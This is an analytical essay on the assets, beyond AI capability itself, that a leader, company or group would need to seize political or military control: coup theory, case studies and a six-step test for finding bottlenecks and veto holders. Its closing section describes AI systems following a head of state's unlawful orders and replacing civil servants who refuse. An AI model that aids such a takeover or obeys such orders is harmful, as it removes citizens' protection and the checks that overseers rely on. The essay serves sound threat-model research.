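# The Assets Needed to Turn AI Capability into Political and Military Control

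## AI capability, power and complementary assets

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change who governs a country and who commands force inside it. Much of the research on that possibility starts with what AI systems will be able to do, which is a separate question from what else their owner would need. A company could have by far the best AI model in the world, one that plans, writes software and finds weaknesses in computer networks better than any human expert. It would still have no police or courts, collect no taxes and command no army. If its directors announced that they now governed the country, few people would have any reason to comply.

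A complementary asset, a term from the economics of innovation, is here anything other than the AI itself that an actor needs to turn AI capability into control. Examples include soldiers, factories, money, access to the payment system, and a public that believes the government is entitled to obedience. Conversion is the step from AI capability to control, which can be political or military. Political control is the ability to make binding decisions for a population and have others carry them out. Military control is the ability to direct organised force in a territory and to prevent others from using it against you. An actor can hold one without the other, at least for a while. For example, a junta that has taken the capital may find that the provincial tax offices ignore it.

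### Power to and power over

An AI system's capability is which tasks it performs and how well, while power depends on an actor and its surroundings. Political theorists use the word "power" in two senses, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt treated power as an ability to act, or "power to". Hobbes defined it as a person's present means of getting some future good. Max Weber and Robert Dahl used the word to mean power over other people. In Dahl's version, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

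Theorists disagree about how "power to" relates to "power over". Steven Lukes, in later work, treats power over others as one kind of ability. Hanna Pitkin thinks the word "power" has two meanings and that trying to merge them is a mistake. Lukes's view is more useful for AI because it allows us to ask what an actor must add to an ability before it amounts to command over people. A model that designs a better drone helps give its owner the power to build drones, but power over a province also requires someone to build, fuel and launch them, and the people who live there to give way.

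In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. AI could give such power to a few through unequal access to the best models or to chips and data centres. An actor could also gain an advantage by combining AI with something it already has, as when a government uses AI together with its security apparatus to repress its citizens. The same model would be of little use for repression to an actor without police.

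### Why inventors lose the gains

Companies face a milder version of this problem. In 1986 the economist David Teece published a paper on why firms that make major inventions so often lose the profits to somebody else. Know-how earns nothing until somebody sells or uses it, which almost always takes other capabilities. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, lists marketing, competitive manufacturing and after-sales support. Distribution channels and an established reputation matter in the same way. Whoever already owns these assets can end up with most of the profits.

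Teece's main example of an inventor that lost out to competitors is EMI, a British company whose products included records and films. EMI developed the CT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, from the research of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Teece calls the scanner the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. It was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed extensive training and servicing. EMI could not provide this, could not easily contract for it, and was slow to realise how much it mattered. General Electric and Technicare, another American firm, already had service organisations and experience selling medical equipment, and they could take EMI's machine apart and copy its essential features.

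General Electric began taking orders for scanners in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the market lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the scanner. The same year, the collapse of its scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries. A lack of complementary assets was probably not the only cause, since the market shrank sharply after the Carter administration began to require official approval for expensive hospital equipment in 1977.

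How much an inventor needs the owners of other assets depends on the kind of asset. Teece calls an asset generic if it doesn't have to be tailored to the invention. Most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory is generic. Many suppliers have it, so the inventor can hire it by contract and replace a supplier who fails to deliver. With a specialised asset, the dependence runs mainly one way. Container shipping, for instance, depended on trucking more than trucking depended on it, because a truck can switch from containers to a flatbed at low cost. With a cospecialised asset, the dependence is mutual. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed the engine. A necessary asset in fixed supply becomes a bottleneck, and its owner can extract profits from both the inventor and imitators. If the technology is easy to copy and a few established firms are the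 only owners of the bottleneck asset, all the profit could go to them.

An inventor whose technology is hard to copy, for example because of an ironclad patent, has time to build or buy the assets it lacks. A long lead over its rivals would give an AI company that time, but a lead of a few months would not, which is one reason why arguments about AI and power so often come back to the size of the lead. Teece allows for one serious threat even to a well-protected inventor, which is that somebody else may have locked up a specialised asset it needs. He adds that firms can rarely do this without the government's cooperation, but that it happens often, as when a state closes its market and so forces a foreign inventor to license the technology to local firms. An actor outside government who seeks political control faces this obstacle from the start, because the state holds most of the police,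 soldiers and courts and does not sell them.

Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, returned to the theory three decades later and classed AI as an enabling technology. Such technologies keep improving and make further inventions easier in the industries that use them. Their pioneers can typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value because so much of the benefit spills over to other firms. Teece based this partly on the fact that deep learning software was often open source, so the gains would depend on who had good data and a distinct product to go with it. This reasoning applies less to a model that its developer keeps proprietary.

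Teece's theory applies only partly to politics. His firms are dividing a profit, so an inventor that gets a small share still has some money, whereas a group that falls just short of controlling a country may have nothing, or be in prison. Political agreements are also harder to enforce. Even in business, Teece thinks it hazardous to rent a specialised asset, because the partner may fail to perform or may learn the technology and become a competitor. When Apple wanted Canon's copier parts for its laser printer, it first had to commit to paying for a certain number of them. Apple and Canon could at least take a dispute to court, but people planning an illegal seizure of power cannot, and an ally who lends them troops can withdraw the troops or take power himself.

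### Armies and economies

Armed forces that invent a technology have also often gained less from it than rivals better placed to use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at operating battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a way to supply them with spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, changed naval warfare by using the carrier as a mobile airfield with its own striking power.

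The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such cases with adoption-capacity theory. To adopt a military innovation, an actor needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of Horowitz's book of the same title. Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He considers two financial factors, the cost of each unit and whether commercial demand or purely military research drives the technology. He also considers whether adoption would disrupt what a force regards as its central task, or lower the standing of its leading officers, such as the fighter pilots who dominate an air force.

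Money alone does not turn new technology into military power. In the mid-19th century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces quickly. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. China had been working on carrier operations for two decades when Horowitz wrote, and was only beginning to get good at them.

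Horowitz drew no firm forecast for AI from this. If commercial algorithms turn out to be close to what armies want, they will spread quickly and the first user's advantage will be short. If only the richest companies and countries can afford the computing, those that are already strong will become stronger. He was writing about narrow systems such as image recognition for drone footage, and AI has since gone far beyond them. The organisational half of his argument remains more applicable, since admirals and generals still have careers to protect. But unlike the aircraft carrier and his other historical cases, a sufficiently capable AI system might help a military to redesign its own training or chain of command.

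Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies, focusing on diffusion, the spread of a technology through all the places that could use it. The Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a notice of Ding's book of the same name, describes how he uses past industrial revolutions and statistical analysis to explain why some states adopted new technologies at scale more successfully than others. In his account, whether a country's institutions could spread an innovation throughout the economy matters more than who introduced it first. Ding therefore judged the United States better placed than China to benefit from AI, because it was more likely to have computer scientists and AI specialists spread across its economy.

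Horowitz and Ding both write about rivalry between states, which plays out over years or decades, whereas a seizure of power can be over in a day. Ding's argument in particular applies mainly to what comes afterwards, when the new rulers have to run the country and defend it against others who also have AI. It has little bearing on who gains control of the ministries in the first place.

### Mann's four sources of power

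Sociologist Michael Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* gives the most useful list of what control over a society rests on: ideological, economic, military and political power. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Churches and political movements have usually held it. Economic power comes from producing, distributing and consuming goods. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power belongs to the state, whose main function is to regulate a territory by making rules and settling disputes.

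Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* gives Mann's reasons for treating military power as separate from the state, though many writers combine the two. The earliest states had little or no military capability, and most states in history did not control all the armed force in the territory they claimed. Armies not controlled by any state where they were based have also waged wars of conquest. Even an army that officially answers to the government is usually a separate institution, which is why military leaders can sometimes overthrow the government.

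Holders of one kind of power can turn it into another. Domhoff compares power to energy, which changes form and has no primary form. In his account of medieval Europe, merchants needed protection from bandits and petty rulers as trade spread over larger territories in the 12th and 13th centuries, so they lent the state money to raise a larger army. Between 1302 and 1315, disciplined infantry with spears defeated mounted nobles in a series of battles. The nobles had until then dominated the peasantry with their own forces, but they increasingly had to turn to the state for a standing army to protect their lands. Both groups depended on the state to convert their power into military protection, and the king controlled the army that the merchants had paid for.

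AI fits awkwardly into this scheme. Mann distinguishes collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some exercise over others. He argues that modern science has enormously increased collective power but has very little distributive power, because scientists put their work at the service of people who hold other kinds of power. In his example, economic, political and military leaders took charge of nuclear technology. The sociologist Ralph Schroeder disagrees and treats science as a structure in its own right, alongside the market and the state.

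If AI follows Mann's pattern, the company with the best model will end up as a supplier to someone else. But Mann's reasons may not all hold for AI. He points out that scientists rarely try to command obedience and that research institutions have almost no capacity to mobilise a mass movement. Nuclear physics gave governments a weapon but left them as dependent as before on soldiers and clerks, whereas AI might do some of their work. Substitution means that AI does the work of a complementary asset, so an actor needs less of that asset. The main dispute is over how far substitution can go.

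### Three routes to control

An actor with advanced AI could try to take control of a country in three ways, and it would lack different assets for each. One is a coup, an illegal and usually sudden seizure of state power by a group using force or the threat of it. The plotters typically need part of the existing army to act for them and the rest not to intervene.

In an executive takeover, a sitting leader removes the checks on their own power, either gradually or all at once. The leader already has a budget, a chain of command and a legal claim to obedience. The main obstacles are the judges, legislators, senior officials and officers who can say no. A veto holder is anyone who can stop the conversion of AI capability into control by withdrawing an asset.

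In the remaining route, an actor outside the government builds a private force of weapons and machines until the state can no longer stop it. The actor would need nobody's permission to use this force, but it starts with almost none of the assets that a president or a general already has.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, set the current debate. It uses the word "coup" broadly enough to cover all three routes, and it expects a great deal of substitution, since sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people on whom even dictators now rely. But two of its three main risk factors depend on governments and armies first deploying such systems in their own institutions, and a would-be ruler can seldom make that decision alone.

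## How to test whether an actor could convert AI into control

An analyst can judge whether a particular president, company or group of investors could turn AI into control of a country by working through six steps:

1. Name the actor, the territory, the route and the period.
2. List the tasks that control would involve.
3. Name the assets that each task needs.
4. For each asset, ask whether the actor owns it, rents it, could take it or must build it. Ask also who could veto its use, and how long a replacement would take.
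5. Ask how far AI could do the asset's work.
6. Find the bottleneck, the scarce asset that limits the result.

### The case and its tasks

"Could an AI company take over?" is too vague to answer because it doesn't specify the kind of takeover, the country or the period. A company might have no chance of staging a coup in the United States next year but some chance of dominating a small, poor state over ten years. A longer period gives the actor more time to acquire what it lacks, but it also gives rivals more time to catch up.

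Control also has to last beyond the first day. Stead and Hobbs distinguish three steps: acquiring power, using it to disempower most people, and entrenching it so that nobody can reverse the result. An actor may complete one step and fail at the next. A group that occupies the finance ministry, for example, still has to pay the police at the end of the month. Six tasks cover most of what a new ruler would have to do.

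| Task | Assets it usually needs | Who could withdraw them |
|---|---|---|
| Seize command | Officers who accept the orders, command and communication systems, some claim to authority | Senior officers, courts, network operators |
| Suppress resistance | Police and soldiers, or machines that can do their work; intelligence on opponents | Rank and file, equipment suppliers |
| Raise revenue | Tax offices, banks, a payment system, an economy that still works | Officials, banks, taxpayers |
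| Keep services running | Power, water, hospitals and the people who operate them | Engineers, utilities, foreign suppliers |
| Deter outside states | Armed forces, weapons, allies | Allied governments, arms suppliers |
| Stay in power | A loyal inner circle, a public that goes along | Ministers, generals, the public |

Which rows are hard depends on the actor's route to control. For a president who refuses to leave office, the first and last rows are the hardest. A private group with its own force would struggle more with revenue and outside states, since nobody abroad recognises it. The difficulty also depends on how long the actor needs to hold power. A junta can survive for weeks on the money already in the treasury, but not for ten years.

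### Who could withdraw an asset

An actor that rents an asset depends on the owner's continued consent. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and a government that runs its administration on their data centres could lose access if they withdrew that consent. Taking an asset by force works better for buildings and machines than for skills, since soldiers can occupy a data centre without knowing how to run it. Building a replacement takes time and requires new suppliers. According to Stead and Hobbs, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, so even an actor with its own data centre would struggle to replace the chips without TSMC's cooperation.

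Owning an asset outright is safer, but others can still block its use. The owner of a drone fleet, for example, needs spare parts, software updates and someone to maintain the drones.

The strength of a veto depends on how soon a refusal would begin to hurt the actor and how soon the actor could find a substitute, so the analyst needs to estimate both. If a foreign supplier stops selling ammunition to an army that has two years' stock and can open its own factory within a year, the refusal costs the army money but does not stop it. If the operators of the capital's power grid walk out, the effect could come within hours. The analyst also needs to judge whether the people who could refuse would be willing to. A central bank may have the legal power to freeze a government's accounts but a governor who would never dare to use it.

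### How far AI makes up for missing assets

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function. A simple version for control is:

Y = [½A^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is AI capability, K is all the other assets and Y is the control that results. ρ (rho) sets how easily A can replace K. Suppose an actor starts with A and K both at 1, so Y is also 1. Its AI then becomes 100 times better while its other assets stay the same.

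| ρ | Y when A = 100 and K = 1 | Y if A doubles again | Y if K doubles instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| close to 0 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 30.25 | 57.3 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |

People who disagree about whether AI makes armies and officials unnecessary are in effect disagreeing about ρ. At a ρ of −1, AI and the other assets work only in combination. A hundredfold improvement in AI less than doubles the actor's control, and no further improvement can raise Y above 2. More soldiers or money would help far more than a better model. At a ρ of 1, AI can fully replace the other assets, so an actor who starts with hardly any of them can make up the difference with AI alone.

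The numbers are only illustrative, because control has no unit of measurement and the equal weights of one half are arbitrary. The value of ρ also varies by asset. It is probably high for intelligence analysts, since AI can already do much of their work. It is lower for checkpoint guards, at least until good robots are cheap, and may be lower still for the belief that a government is entitled to obedience. Anyone applying the test should therefore estimate a range for ρ separately for each asset.

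A range is sensible because ρ is hard to measure even with good data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers' work can replace computing power inside AI companies. They used data on wages, staff and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the mix of computing and staff changed as their relative prices changed. Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that one input replaces the other quite easily. When they instead measured computing by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the newest models, the estimate fell to roughly zero, meaning almost no substitution. In the example above, an elasticity of 2.58 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.61 and a Y of about 35, while an elasticity of zero leaves Y at 1. Whitfill and Wu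 had only 27 observations and had to guess some of the figures, but an analyst of coups would have much worse data.

Substitution can also change as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a similar formula to AI research but lets the weights change with the share of tasks that AI can do. The tasks that only people can do set a ceiling on output, however plentiful AI becomes. With the paper's elasticity of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times what people could produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them. The tasks left to people therefore limit output much less at 90% than at 50%.

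Applying this to politics takes some care because some tasks of government require a particular person or institution to agree, whereas in research it makes little difference who does a task. For example, a court may have to declare an election valid. A better AI might write the ruling, but it would have no authority to issue it. Bottlenecks can also become more limiting as everything else speeds up. In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), extra AI adds less and less if human labour or computing fails to keep pace.

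### When rivals have similar AI

An actor's control also depends on its opponents' AI and other assets. A company with A at 100 and K at 1 might face a government with ordinary AI (A at 1) but ten times the other assets (K at 10). At a ρ of −1, the company narrowly leads, 1.98 to 1.82. If the government then obtains a model half as good as the company's, its score rises to 16.7, while the company's stays at 1.98. When AI and other assets are complements and the AI is easy to copy, the advantage passes to whoever holds the scarce assets, much as in Teece's account of inventors.

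When ρ is 1, the same copy raises the government from 5.5 to 30, but the company stays ahead at 50.5. So a rival's access to AI is reassuring only to the extent that other assets still matter. If AI can replace nearly all of them, even a modest lead in AI could decide the outcome.

The gap between open-weight and closed models partly measures how long such a lead might last. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

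Other measures give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. This estimate is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up once the closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task a model can complete.

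Open-weight models tend to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than on general scores, and hacking matters more for control. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on long attacks against simulated company networks it matched only those from nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported no further narrowing with the newer GLM-5.3.

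All these figures probably understate the real gap. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models are usually more robust than open models with similar scores. An actor planning a takeover would also use its best internal model, which may be well ahead of anything on sale. Its opponents are not limited to open-weight models. A government could turn to a competing AI company, but it would again be renting access that the company could withdraw. Nobody could withdraw weights the government had downloaded, though it would need the chips to run them.

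The next step is to compare the lead with the time the rest of the plan takes. A company that is six months ahead but needs three years to assemble a force will spend most of those years facing opponents with models as good as the one it started with. The lead could grow if AI begins to speed up its own development. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating without any extra chips or researchers.

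### Published measures of power

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure who holds power over AI or through it. The narrowest measures cover only the AI itself. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), for instance, proposes to rate countries by their computing power and the number of frontier models they have produced. This measures A in the formula above but leaves out K.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, apply Dahl's definition of power to pairs of actors, so a company has no total amount of power, only power over particular others. For each pair they would record six things:

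- the resources the first actor can draw on
- the means by which it uses them
- which of the other's actions it can affect
- how far it changes the likelihood of those actions
- what exerting the influence costs the first actor
- what complying costs the other

They stress that resources do nothing by themselves and warn against reducing power to one number. Looking at actors in pairs is useful for studying vetoes, because a company may have great influence over its users and university research but none over an infantry battalion. An overall score would hide this difference.

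The index has no scores yet. Kim and colleagues set out the concept and suggest that expert panels choose the indicators over several rounds of surveys. They judge that the largest disparities are between technology companies and everyone else, with the companies gaining. But they are concerned with power to shape how society develops and uses AI, for example by funding research or lobbying for favourable laws. A company could score very highly on that kind of power without being any closer to commanding an army.

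*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts power into five kinds: economic power, control over information, influence over how people interpret it, authority that people accept as legitimate, and physical force. It then sets out what the people, the state, enterprises and AI each hold of each kind. Under physical force, for example, the people have mass protest, the state has the military and police, enterprises own infrastructure and industrial plant, and AI has robotics. This is a useful checklist for naming the assets a task needs, and listing legitimacy separately makes it harder to forget.

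The scheme from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues is less useful for deciding who could seize control. They treat some AI systems as actors in their own right because other institutions already have to adjust to what these systems do. But assessing a takeover by people requires knowing whose orders the robots follow, and a separate column for AI leaves that out. The scheme also treats the state as one actor and assumes a liberal democracy with working checks and balances, so it cannot represent an executive takeover.

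### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count an asset that somebody else can withdraw. Access can depend on how the actor uses the asset. A cloud provider that rents out thousands of chips for a customer-service product might cut off the same customer on learning that the chips were helping to run a coup. Engineers, banks and insurers might also stop working with an actor for this reason. An inventory made in normal times will therefore overstate how strong almost any actor would be during an illegal seizure of power.

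Analysts also confuse a state's assets with those of its leader. A president who wants to ignore a court ruling can use only the soldiers who would go along with it, even if the country has a million. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have always needed a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Company leaders have also depended on boards and senior executives. Stead and Hobbs share Forethought's worry that AI could let a leader do without such people. Until that happens, the analyst should count as the leader's assets only the parts of the state that would obey an unlawful order.

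Revenue is another misleading figure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, its current subscription income projected over a year, at more than $65 billion. That is more than most countries spend on defence, but a company has to pay for computing and staff first, and its investors expect much of the rest to go into the next model. The revenue may not last either. Cloutier and colleagues say the newest open-weight models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought it in.

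Finally, many scenarios give the attacker advanced AI but leave the defenders as they are today. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own networks or spot unusual orders. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, which works when they have access to the best closed models. If the attacker is the company that built the best model, or a leader with exclusive access to it, the attacker gets that time instead.

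## Soldiers, police and officials: the enforcement apparatus

An enforcement apparatus is the soldiers, police, officials and machines that carry out a ruler's orders and punish refusal. Machines have so far been a small part of it, so every ruler has depended on people who could refuse. A general can keep his troops in their barracks, and a tax inspector can deliberately lose a file. The ruler can usually dismiss or jail one person who refuses, but if thousands refuse at once, the government may fall. Anyone thinking of refusing therefore has to guess what the others will do.

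### Coups as coordination games

The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups around that guess. Singh thinks a coup is closer to what game theorists call a coordination game than to a battle or an election. In a coordination game, each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, and so acts on a belief about them, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. In his book *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh rejects the older views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or that it resembles an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

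A colonel who prefers the government may still join a coup if he thinks it is likely enough to succeed. Suppose that being on the government's side is worth 3 to him if it survives, being on the rebels' side is worth 2 if they win, and being on the losing side is worth nothing. If he puts the rebels' chance of winning at p, joining them is worth 2p and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − p), so he joins once p passes 0.6. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a small force can take over a country whose army mostly dislikes it, provided the rest of the army believes the force has already won.

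Singh's evidence comes from a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews, according to his Naval War College faculty page, *Naunihal Singh*. Many of the interviews were with officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of these officers told Singh their politics had little to do with which side they took. They backed whoever looked likely to win, partly to protect their own soldiers.

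The Soviet coup of August 1991 is Singh's hardest case, because the top military officers supported it and it still failed. In his account, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's people persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

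Critics have found cases that fit Singh's argument less well. During Turkey's failed coup of 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points to a 1967 attempt in Ghana that Singh counts in his favour, in which the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. Orbach adds that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. In February 1936, young Japanese officers occupied much of central Tokyo and some senior generals wavered, but once the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, nobody with influence could go on supporting it.

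These cases count against Singh's claims about broadcasting and ideology more than against his central idea. After the emperor's order, every general also knew what the others would do. But they knew this only because they all already regarded his word as final, so the order's effect depended on his legitimacy.

### How often coups succeed

Four datasets put the success rate at about half.

| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
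|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

The totals differ because the datasets define coups differently. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count only open attempts by people inside the state to unseat the sitting executive, and call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, require ten days. The table excludes plots that never led to an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 281 such plots, and including them lowers the success rate in its data to 41%.

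The one-in-two success rate for coups is a poor guide to most of the AI scenarios. It doesn't measure whether the plotters kept control for longer than about a week. Powell and Thyne exclude sitting leaders who seize extra powers, as well as mercenaries and other outsiders, so their figures give no base rate for an executive takeover or for an AI company with a private force. Coups are also rare in rich democracies. Only 12 of the 457 attempts they count took place in Europe, and four of those succeeded.

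Albrecht and colleagues find that coup attempts by officers at the top of the military and political hierarchy succeed much more often than attempts from the middle and lower ranks. Singh finds the same and explains it by coordination, since an order from the chief of staff is better evidence of what the army will do than an order from a captain. A company director has no military rank, so however good the company's model is at planning, the company would need somebody inside the army whom other officers expect their colleagues to follow.

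### South Korea, December 2024

Even a commander-in-chief's orders may not be enough. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. A military decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers and police went to seal off the Assembly building. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so the plan depended on keeping the members out.

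Yoon's attempt to impose martial law failed within hours. Some lawmakers climbed the fence around the Assembly, while staff inside piled furniture against the doors to hold off special forces. About 190 of the 300 members reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. The head of the special warfare command, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to have the lawmakers dragged out, and that he had not done so. A colonel in the capital's defence command, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had told reinforcements to stop short of the bridge leading to the Assembly. Many of the soldiers who reached the Assembly moved slowly and avoided using force.

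The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because the crowd resisted and the troops and police acted half-heartedly.

Yoon has since faced several trials. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and he appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, making it final (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). That case covered his failure to let the Cabinet deliberate, a falsified proclamation, and his use of the presidential security service, which obeyed him for longer than the army did, to resist arrest weeks after his impeachment.

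Another of the trials is more relevant to judging AI. Prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His defence minister also got 23 years, and the head of military counterintelligence got 10.

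The drone unit flew its missions, while the soldiers at the Assembly hung back. A drone flight takes few people, can stay secret, and doesn't require the launch team to confront members of parliament face to face. The crews may well not have known what the flights were for. This is only one case, but it suggests that a leader could become somewhat less vulnerable to refusal well before machines replace soldiers altogether, just by needing fewer of them and keeping them further from the people affected.

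### From the capital to the country

Holding a population takes a much larger force than seizing command. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, perhaps a few thousand soldiers, when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A force that size could not patrol a large country, collect its taxes or put down a strike in another city.

The usual rule of thumb for the larger task is 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. It goes back to James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who compared past operations in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). Peaceful places got by with 1 to 4 police per 1,000 people. Britain's campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland took about 20, counting soldiers and police together. For a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United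 States, the rule gives:

340,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 6,800,000

The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and a little over 700,000 state and local police officers. Together that is about 6 for every 1,000 residents. Many of the troops are abroad or in jobs such as ship maintenance.

The rule has weak support. Quinlivan had only a handful of cases, and the best known are British. Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule on 171 campaigns in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011). Campaigns with more troops per inhabitant had somewhat better results, but he found no threshold at 20 or any other number. The rule also assumes serious, widespread resistance, and a government that most people tolerate needs far fewer security personnel. If only a tenth of the population lived in places that resisted, the same ratio would require 680,000 personnel there, plus ordinary policing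 elsewhere.

The 6.8 million is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the people needed to rule an entire hostile country, and it helps show how much work AI would have to take over. If AI let each person do the work of ten, the number would fall to 680,000. If each did the work of a hundred, it would fall to 68,000, still far more people than any plotter could personally know or trust.

A ruler who lacks reliable troops can sometimes get them from another country. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked a military base in the capital, then moved towards the presidential palace and the national broadcaster. Russia's Africa Corps reportedly helped loyal forces defeat them, and Algeria sent four fighter jets, according to *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The junta survived, but Moscow now has more influence over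 whether it stays in power.

The revolt also showed how control of an army can weaken. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) traces the revolt to junior officers and frontline soldiers who bore the losses of a war against jihadists that the junta had promised to win. The year before, soldiers at a remote garrison had mutinied over supplies and living conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

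### Personnel that cannot refuse

Forethought's most important argument starts from the fact that machines do not mutiny over pay or casualties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the argument first to armies and then to the civil service.

A coup today requires persuading soldiers to take part. In mature democracies this rarely works, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots and drones that fully replaced soldiers would remove the need to persuade anyone. Armies would be cautious about deploying them, but a war or the fear of falling behind a rival could rush the decision.

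If machines replaced soldiers, somebody would have to decide whose orders they follow. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, and so has a credible reason to demand the machines' obedience. Designers might train a system to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when they conflict. The system might then carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers would have refused. A few battalions have been enough to seize power before, so only part of the army would need to consist of machines.

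AI could take over the work of the civil service without robots. Forethought imagines a popular president who deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch and instructs them to prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and AI systems take over their work. The president can then use the state for surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents. Strikes become less effective once AI can do the strikers' jobs. Eventually, the ruler could also replace the allies who helped with the takeover.

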